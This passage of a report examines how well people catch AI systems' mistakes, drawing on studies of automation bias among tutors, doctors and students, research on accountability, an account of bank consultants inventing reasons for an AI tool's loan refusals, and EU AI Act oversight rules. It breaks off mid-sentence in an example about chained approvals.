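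The reviewer in the formula always settles on an answer, whereas a real one could say she doesn't know. Wrong AI advice makes people less willing to say so, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) leaves open whether this also happens when the advice is usually right.

Finally, the rates may change over time. A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking carefully, so h could fall as p rises. Her skill may also fade, or never develop. Osano describes a field experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. Those students did better during practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not have this effect.

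### Discrimination and caution

The difference between h and f depends on how well a reviewer can tell wrong answers from right ones and how suspicious she has to be before she rejects an answer. These two factors are easy to confuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates them. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker have proposed using it to study human oversight of AI.

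The theory measures the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The lawyer has a d′ of about 1.8, and the reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious raises both h and f, but her d′ stays the same.

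The lawyer could avoid lowering the accuracy of the system that is right 99 per cent of the time by demanding stronger grounds before rejecting an answer. With the same d′ of 1.8, she could reject only 1 per cent of right answers and about 30 per cent of wrong ones, which would put accuracy very slightly above 99 per cent. If a reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones were told to be more careful, she would reject more of both, and accuracy would fall further because her replacements are worse than the AI's answers.

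### Tutors and untrained volunteers

Experiments can estimate h and f for real people, though they can't test the formula, which is only arithmetic. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first studied guidelines that recommended praising specific effort over saying "good job". They then made 20 judgments alone and 80 with GPT-4's verdict shown, sometimes with an explanation or highlighting. The researchers chose the examples so that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time.

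With the AI's help, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 71.4 to about 75.5 per cent, and the tutors' rose from 69.6 to about 71.6 per cent. The volunteers agreed with about 80 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with about 70 per cent for the tutors. They still gained more because the AI was usually right and they rejected only 11 per cent of its correct verdicts, compared with 18 per cent for the tutors.

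The tutors were about as good at spotting errors as the other group, with a d′ of about 0.4 for both, calculated from the group averages. The tutors simply rejected more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. The two groups' ratios were 1.7 and 1.9, well below the 4 that a reviewer needs on a yes-or-no question when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

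The study provides little evidence about real expertise, because the tutors did no better than the volunteers when neither group used AI. The difference in how much the AI helped the two groups was also small enough to be due to chance. But the results do show that experience in a job doesn't necessarily give someone the ability to catch an AI system's mistakes in that job.

When participants saw the AI's written explanations, they accepted more of its verdicts, both right and wrong, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. They also took about 10 to 12 seconds over each judgment, compared with 6 or 7 when they saw only the verdict.

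### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors have much more of the relevant knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in a randomised trial. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

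Doctors whose AI recommendations had no planted errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations had planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, against 76.1 per cent in the second. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group got the diagnosis right in roughly 62 per cent of those cases. They would then have caught or ignored many of the errors, which is better than Chen's participants managed, though doctors may notice errors more easily in their own field. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with the faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone.

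An experiment with mammograms shows more clearly what experience adds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they thought came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and had made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

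| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, though they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. A hospital that watched the groups work with a system that was nearly always right would therefore have had little reason to prefer the most experienced radiologists.

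Confidence is a poor guide to which decisions are wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI tool suggested it and 40 per cent of the time when the tool was wrong. They tended to feel more confident when using the tool, whether or not the tool was right.

Results were much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and just 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists knew the subject well, but the AI's accuracy also helped a lot to keep that number low. It made so few errors that even reviewers who caught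 none of them would have made few mistakes as a result.

### Doctors who read the sources

Opening a cited source to check an answer seems like a limited task. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when doctors do it. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

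Checking the sources gave the doctors useful evidence about whether the AI's answers were right. On questions that three doctors rated, the AI was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent when they didn't. Rejecting the answers without that support would have caught about 13 of the AI's 24 wrong answers on those questions, but it would also have rejected 25 of its 168 right ones.

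The sources also misled doctors. When doctors had first answered correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the apparent support wasn't assigned at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways. But the result fits the distinction between confirming that a source exists, which anyone can do, and deciding whether a study of one skin disease applies to a particular patient, which takes medical judgment. Doctors sometimes get this wrong too.

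The doctors would have done even better by accepting every answer the AI gave. The study's counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, about five points more than the doctors achieved with its help. Accepting every answer would have corrected the 61 wrong answers they kept when the AI was right, but would also have made them wrong in the 31 cases where they rightly kept their own.

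That doesn't mean dermatologists should follow the system in a clinic. The questions came from public collections that developers could have included in the system's training data. When Chanda and colleagues tested a version of the system on open-ended questions from recent case reports, it got 62 per cent right. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a doctor who expected 87.5 per cent accuracy on cases like those could be badly overrating the system.

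The counts also suggest that questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for doctors too. The doctors' unaided answers were right 73 per cent of the time when the AI was right, but only 52 per cent of the time when it was wrong and their help would have been most useful.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

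Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with access to it got 71 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it.

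This kind of answer is easy to check. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. The participants mostly didn't do this short check, or did it badly.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Because the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, we can't tell which of them made the difference. (Making people responsible for the result is a different incentive, and may not work in the same way.)

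| Reviewers | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, Chen and colleagues | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Online volunteers, Chen and colleagues | 20% | 11% | 1.9 |
| Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 5.4 |

The rates from the third experiment can go into the formula to estimate how review by these people would affect the accuracy of a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. This assumes that their replacement answers would be as accurate as their unaided ones, which were right 42 per cent of the time without payment and feedback and 64 per cent with them. Review without payment and feedback would lower accuracy from 90 to about 84 per cent, while review with them would leave it at about 90. So even a reviewer who rejected wrong answers five times as often as right ones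 would add little or nothing to accuracy, though people might review differently if they knew the system was that good.

The experiments don't establish that participants were wrong to follow the chatbot, though the word "surrender" suggests they were. The chatbot was wrong about half the time only because the researchers had made it so, and participants in the first two experiments received no feedback that could have shown them this. Any reliance on the chatbot, however sensible, would have raised accuracy when its answers were right and lowered accuracy when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

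### When following gives better decisions

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and the results were better when people created something, such as text. If people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, but if the AI was more accurate, adding people tended to make the results worse.

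The formula helps explain this pattern. People who outperform the AI on a task probably have a good c and some ability to recognise the AI's mistakes. People who do worse than the AI are likely to be weak on both, and they need a higher ratio of h to f to improve accuracy.

The experiments in that analysis predate today's systems, but later medical research has often had similar results. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors in a more recent trial improved with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone. It also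 cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one, though results varied widely between studies and the risk of bias was substantial. AI therefore seems to help doctors, but it is less clear that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

All of these comparisons use tasks that have an answer key and usually include all the relevant facts. At work, someone reviewing an AI's answer about a contract may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the supplier missed its last three deliveries. That would make her a better reviewer than the experiments suggest, at least on contracts where that knowledge matters.

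Forecasting is harder to assess. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in 2025 that they had asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, others talked to their peers, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse. But everyone was predicting one price on one date, and the optimistic forecasts would have looked good if the shares had soared that month. The rise in confidence is better evidence, because it didn't depend on what the market did. Nobody could check the forecasts when they were made, and nobody had measured how often ChatGPT was right about such forecasts.

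The track-record argument for deferring to a more accurate system therefore holds unless the person can recognise enough of its mistakes to make up for the right answers she would reject. The procurement manager probably can't do that on clause 14. If her company's lawyers have found the system's reviews of similar contracts reliable, she will make better decisions by following its answer on that clause than by trying to judge it.

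She should still run the bounded checks. Suppose she checks whether the clauses say what the review claims and whether the cited judgments exist, and rejects the review only if either answer is no. Sound reviews would rarely fail, so f would be close to zero. If the checks caught 30 per cent of the bad reviews and her replacements were right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy would rise from 90 to about 92 per cent. If she also rejected reviews because the legal reasoning felt wrong to her, she would probably lose more accuracy than she had gained from the checks.

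## Being answerable for a decision and being able to judge it

Sign-off is the formal approval of a piece of work by someone accountable for it. If the contract goes wrong, the procurement manager who signed it must explain her decision and bear the consequences, but being accountable doesn't help her tell whether a court would enforce clause 14.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can do her job properly if she has:

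- responsibility for the outcome, which gives her a reason to care whether the answer is right
- enough knowledge to judge the answer
- the authority to reject it
- time to look at it.

A company can give the manager responsibility, authority and time by rewriting her job description, but knowledge of contract law takes years to acquire. She already answers for the contract, can refuse to sign it, and has a week to decide. She lacks only the legal knowledge to judge clause 14. Another week or a promotion wouldn't help her judge it unless she used the time or authority to bring in a lawyer.

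Now suppose she had practised as a contract lawyer before moving into procurement. She reads clause 22 and sees a problem the AI review missed. But under company policy, any contract that passes the AI review goes ahead, and her job is to enter the details and write to the supplier. She knows the answer is wrong but can only complain.

Or suppose the company gives the job to a qualified lawyer who can block any contract, and sends her 60 of them a day. In an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each contract, or 12 seconds a page if each is 40 pages long. If a proper check takes an hour, she can check eight and has to approve the other 52 without one.

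A lawyer in another department might have the knowledge and time to check the contract and the power to block it, but know that nobody will ever ask her about it. She may still check it carefully out of professional pride, but the company has given her no other reason to.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose similar conditions for overseeing AI systems. They say people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it, and that their organisation must also give them time and resources. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They don't expect one person to meet every condition alone. A radiologist might correct the system's errors on individual scans while someone else watches for a gradual decline in its performance.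 But sharing the work helps only if the person who spots a problem can reach someone with the authority to act.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each reasoning question. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the deadline lowered accuracy from 20 to 12 per cent on questions the chatbot got wrong, and from 80 to 71 per cent on questions it got right. People who barely used the chatbot also did worse with a deadline. Time pressure seems to have damaged people's work in general, since it did not reliably make them worse at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to follow. These were short puzzles, so the results may not apply to someone who has eight minutes for a contract and can't read it all.

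### Accountability and effort

Accountability can make people try harder, and it works best when that is all they need to do. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied this in simulated flights.

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Six times, the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments contradicted. On average, students followed about four of these six recommendations, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of about 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed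 about 0.2.

The students who followed the aid didn't think it was infallible. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Because it was usually right, they did better overall than the students who had no aid. They didn't need any expertise to catch its mistakes, since the correct information was on the screen in front of them.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students answerable for their performance on a task of this kind. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations. It therefore matters what people are answerable for. A company that judges the procurement manager by how quickly contracts go through gives her a reason to be quick.

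*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for the result.

It is less clear that holding people accountable works on professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel so responsible that being told they are accountable adds little. Those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through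 the results, and conscientious pilots might both check more and feel more accountable.

People who are formally responsible for a decision don't always feel responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, points out that people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it, including with a machine. This tendency may be stronger in some people than in others. In *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025), 810 people judged whether statements about food were facts or myths and could ask ChatGPT for help. Those who tended to leave decisions to others reported relying on ChatGPT more and spent less time on its explanations.

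BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help, but replacing a candidate's single overall score with ratings on several factors did. A recruiter who sees only an overall score of 4 out of 5 has little to check, even if she feels responsible for the decision.

### When accountability improves judgment

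In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more critically about their own reasoning. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reach decisions rather than in specific outcomes.

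The manager is mostly accountable in a different way. She knows that the head of operations wants the supplier signed by Friday, and people who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgement towards it. Nobody will ask how she made the decision unless there is a dispute, and by then she will have signed. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who have to justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it.

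Extra effort can also make judgments worse. In experiments by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted students' grades from a useful fact and some irrelevant details. The details made their predictions less extreme than the useful fact justified, and people who were held accountable for their predictions gave the details more weight. Similarly, a manager who reads an AI review three times because her job depends on it may spend the extra time on its tone and headings.

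Accountability can reduce mistakes that people make because they are careless or overlook something. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it has no effect on mistakes that come purely from a lack of training in a formal rule, such as how to combine probabilities, because no amount of effort will supply the rule. This is the most relevant finding for the manager, who doesn't know the legal rules that determine whether clause 14 is enforceable.

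Accountability may also make people reject good answers. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, discusses the possibility that people who expect to justify a decision examine their advisers more critically, and so are less persuaded by an algorithm's high but imperfect accuracy rate. If the manager could tell good reviews from bad ones, greater suspicion might save the company money. But in the simple model of review, a suspicious reviewer who can't tell them apart rejects more of both.

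### Experiments with generative AI

There is still little evidence on accountability and generative AI. Wilkins notes in a thesis that little research has examined accountability in work with automation of any kind. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial in which people forecast demand for a product, will test how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects reliance on it, but it is due to run until December 2027. For now, the closest experiments mostly use financial incentives.

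*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports several such experiments. (The Next Web's article covered the same research.) Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and could decline to answer at no cost.

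| Experiment | With AI, no payment | With AI, payment | Without AI, no payment | Without AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, one reminder of the stakes | 10% correct | 17% correct | 28% correct | 33% correct |
| Advice on request, a reminder before every question | 11% correct | 16% correct | 28% correct | 27% correct |

Payment improved the scores of people with AI in the first two experiments. One likely reason is that they asked for its advice less often, on about 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in the first experiment, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the second. In the third experiment the advice appeared automatically, so people could ignore it but not avoid seeing it, and payment raised the share of right answers from 7 to 14 per cent.

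For people without AI, payment raised accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in the next. This is roughly what we would expect if incentives affect how people use what they know. Being paid can lead someone to stop copying a bad source or search her memory a little longer, but concentrating won't help if she never noticed the colour of the uniform.

Being accountable differs from being paid in that people may be asked for their reasons, which can lead them to look for some. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, people said they checked AI output more when it was going to customers or others outside the firm who might challenge it. One sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seemed "quite correct", they had to do research to find "the reference points to defend what it has outputted".

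Accountability is useful here because the search may turn up a mistake, but looking for references to defend an answer is not the same as testing it. The procurement manager could find three articles saying that courts usually enforce liability limits and show them to her boss, but she still couldn't tell whether they apply to clause 14. Accountability would help her much more if it led her to call a lawyer.

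### Experts who could not overrule the system

Knowledge is of limited use to a reviewer who has no authority. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied a large German bank, a company that develops new plant varieties, and the recruitment department of a consumer goods company. All three had introduced an AI tool to make decisions that experts used to make. The experts couldn't easily overrule it, but they still had to present its decisions to their clients.

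The bank's loan consultants used to be able to approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. From 2017, management told them to enter the customer's details and click "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of bullet points that approximated its reasons. Consultants often couldn't make sense of them. One wanted to know how someone with an above-average income and no debts could be in an "unstable financial situation".

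The consultants worried that customers would begin to see them as unnecessary, so they kept the page to themselves and gave reasons of their own. One said it was convenient to blame a new income threshold, supposedly due to inflation or the currency market, and asked, "How should the customer know?" In a meeting the researchers observed, a consultant told a customer that the bank had refused his loan because of his credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about.

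Customers rarely argued. One said, "I guess you know best", and another thought of trying a different bank. Most customers applied for a loan only once every few years, so the consultants heard little about how unconvincing their explanations were and kept giving them.

These customers were giving epistemic credit to a person, and a few years earlier they might have had good grounds for it. The consultant was still an expert, but that expertise now had little to do with the decision. Having to answer to the customer gave consultants a reason to sound as if they understood the tool's decisions, but it didn't lead them to check those decisions, because they had no power to change them.

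The experts in the other two companies dealt with the same clients repeatedly. The seed sorters also began with vague explanations, such as the colour of the seeds, but gradually started using the tool's graphs when talking to the managers they supplied. The recruiters had to convince senior managers who thought they knew just as much about choosing staff, so they based their explanations mainly on the tool's scores and graphs. Mayer and colleagues conclude that clients understood and accepted decisions more readily when experts had learned what those clients needed and adapted their explanations.

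A well-adapted explanation could win acceptance for a bad decision, so acceptance is not evidence that a decision was right. Interviews and observation can't show whether the bank's tool chose borrowers better than its consultants had. If it did, letting the consultants overrule it freely might have led to more bad loans. The bank could still have given them a way to report refusals that made no sense, and allowed them to tell customers that they didn't know the reason.

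### Blame for the nearest person

The loan consultants mostly risked their reputations, but someone in a similar position can face much more serious blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in an article of that name (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened.

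One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had signalled the valve to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who did make mistakes, but they were relying on misleading instruments.

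The procurement manager could easily end up in the same position. The developer's terms may tell users to verify every answer, and her company may require a human to approve every contract. If clause 14 fails in court, the developer and the company can both say that she was the safeguard.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms and shifts responsibility for the results onto front-line staff. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that oversight can become a checkpoint that preserves accountability in name only.

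Green is right that nobody should assume oversight works, but people vary widely in how well they do it. Experienced radiologists, for instance, caught many more bad suggestions than inexperienced ones did. His argument about legitimacy is plausible but harder to test, because it depends on how many bad systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human check. Loan consultants who invent reasons for a computer's decision seem to be a good example of what he fears.

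His remedy is to require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would have a chance to examine both the justification and the evidence. A company could apply this by planting known errors in some contract reviews and checking whether the manager finds them. If she finds none, the company can no longer count her approval as a safeguard.

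### Reasons to keep a named person

Organisations still have a reason to make individuals accountable, because otherwise someone harmed by a decision may have nobody to complain to. A customer who has lost a loan because of a false entry in his file needs a person who can recheck the file, correct it and change the decision. He gains little from a consultant's name on the letter if the consultant can't do this.

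Accountability also gives people an incentive to find competent help. In the earlier example, a lawyer charged £2,000 to check a contract and prevented nearly all of an average loss of £10,000. But if the fee comes out of the manager's budget and the losses come out of somebody else's, the fee looks like a waste to her. Making her answerable for the losses as well would correct that.

The incentive works only if she can hire the lawyer. A manager who answers for the losses but has no budget for advice can either sign the contract unchecked or delay it by refusing. If her company blames her for signing bad contracts but never for turning away good ones, she will probably refuse too often.

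A company can fairly hold the manager accountable for whether she got a competent answer and whether she did the checks she could. Blaming her for not knowing the law is much harder to defend if the company knew she had no legal training when it gave her the job.

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina also considers responsibility before a decision is made. She asks how someone who wants to do the right thing should treat an AI system's output while still deciding, whereas philosophers usually ask whom we may blame after something has gone wrong. She argues that responsible decision-making includes a duty to evaluate one's reasons.

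In her example, you are deciding whether to take an animal home to your family. You can't see it, and you have only an AI system's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but you don't know that every wolf in its original set of pictures was standing in snow, or that it identifies wolves by the snow. It might classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

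You couldn't examine the animal yourself, but you could ask what kinds of pictures the success rate came from, or leave the animal where it is until a vet has seen it. Babushkina thinks relying on AI doesn't generally excuse people, because they are still free and can get relevant information. That is reasonable if the information exists and they know what to ask for. Few people would think to ask about snow, which is a reason to involve someone who understands how such systems fail.

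### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure that the people who oversee some AI systems are competent to do so. Its strictest oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use to choose job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. An ordinary company's review of a supplier contract is not classed as high-risk, so the procurement manager's employer would not have to meet these requirements for it.

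Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

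Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers authority explicitly and seems to cover knowledge. It doesn't mention time, though a regulator could argue that someone with eight minutes for each case lacks support. The legal duty falls on the organisation, not the overseer, which gives the overseer some protection from becoming a crumple zone.

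These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The weak point is the word "competence". The Act's introductory notes explain it with particular reference to AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work and what risks they carry. Someone with excellent AI literacy could still be unable to tell whether a diagnosis is right. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of AI training, but their diagnostic scores were still lower when the researchers planted errors in the advice. If regulators accept a certificate in AI literacy as proof of competence, organisations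 could comply with Article 26 and still have overseers who can't recognise a wrong answer. Gaube and colleagues set a better standard by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

European data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Under regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as fully automated if a human gives it only a token check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The bank's loan consultants would not have met this standard because they lacked the authority.

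### Directors who rely on experts

Company law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Directors are responsible for decisions about tax, engineering, accounting and law, though no board has all of that knowledge. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects them when they rely on an outside expert, if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's professional competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

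Directors can lose this protection by relying carelessly. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had failed to inform themselves properly before agreeing to sell the company. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The court refused to treat the talk as a report the directors could rely on, partly because the chief executive knew too little about the agreement.

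Relying on good experts doesn't excuse directors from checks they can do themselves. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers had prepared the accounts and outside auditors had examined them. But the directors knew about the debts, and the judge held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the mistake, which is a bounded check in the previous section's sense.

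The reasoning behind these rules fits the procurement manager's position rather well. Under the law, a person can be responsible for a decision without being able to judge all of it. The test is whether she had good grounds for trusting the source on this kind of question and used the knowledge she did have. A manager who relied on a system that the company's lawyers had tested on similar contracts, and who checked the review's account of clause 14 against the contract itself, would have met both conditions.

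Extending the rules themselves to software is harder. Delaware's statute refers to an expert as a "person", and an AI system isn't one. The distinction matters because a human expert can lose her licence, and the company can often sue her if her advice was negligent. She can also refuse a question outside her field, which a chatbot will often answer. If directors could rely on software in the same way, they might escape liability for a bad decision while the company had nobody to recover its losses from.

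On the other hand, the statute doesn't require an expert to be right, or directors to understand her reasoning. If a system has a better record than most lawyers on a type of question, it would be odd for the law to protect directors who asked a mediocre lawyer and penalise those who used the system. The easiest solution under the present wording is for a human expert to vouch for the software. The company's lawyers could report to the board on the reviews they had graded. The directors would then be relying on the lawyers' judgment of the system, which is within the lawyers' competence if they know how to test it.

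The statute's protection for directors doesn't cover the manager, but her employer could give her something similar. It could promise not to blame her for a bad contract if she used the approved system on a type of contract the lawyers had tested it on, ran the checks they had given her, and reported any warning sign on their list, such as a clause that puts the contract under foreign law. The lawyers would answer for the tests and the list, and the company for deciding that one bad review in 20 was acceptable.

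## How unchecked answers pass through an organisation

When the procurement manager accepts an AI system's answer, other people often rely on it too, and they usually know less than she does about where it came from.

Suppose a client asks a manager's company for a report on the company's main supply contracts, because the client wants to know what would happen if a supplier failed to deliver. The manager has an AI system draft the report. According to the draft, a court would probably make the supplier pay for late deliveries, and at the bottom is a suggestion that a lawyer confirm this. She tidies the text, deletes the line about the lawyer because it looks odd in a finished report, and sends the file to the head of operations with her name on the cover.

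He sees a report by a colleague he knows to be careful. He doesn't know that she used AI, and he assumes that she spoke to the company's lawyers, as she did last time. He corrects a delivery date, changes "a court would probably make the supplier pay" to "the supplier must pay", and approves the report.

The client receives a document with a company logo, an author and an approver. One of its staff enters the contracts in a list of business risks as "reviewed, low risk".

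Nobody in this chain has lied, and the head of operations usefully checked a date he knew about. But to the client, his approval seems to cover the legal claim too. Only the manager saw the advice to ask a lawyer, and only she and her boss saw the word "probably".

On Hardwig's account, a chain like this can be sound if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. If the company's lawyers had tested the system on contracts like these, and the report mentioned the tests, the client would have the same grounds as the manager for believing it. A client who sees only two names has to guess how the report was produced, and will probably guess that a lawyer was involved.

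### What three approvals are worth

The figures in the following example are this report's own. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 reports, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and three people must approve each one before it goes to a client. The client assumes that each approver lets all the right reports through and stops half of the wrong ones that reach them. On that assumption, 50 wrong reports get past the first approver, 25 past the second and about 12.5 past the third. The client therefore believes that

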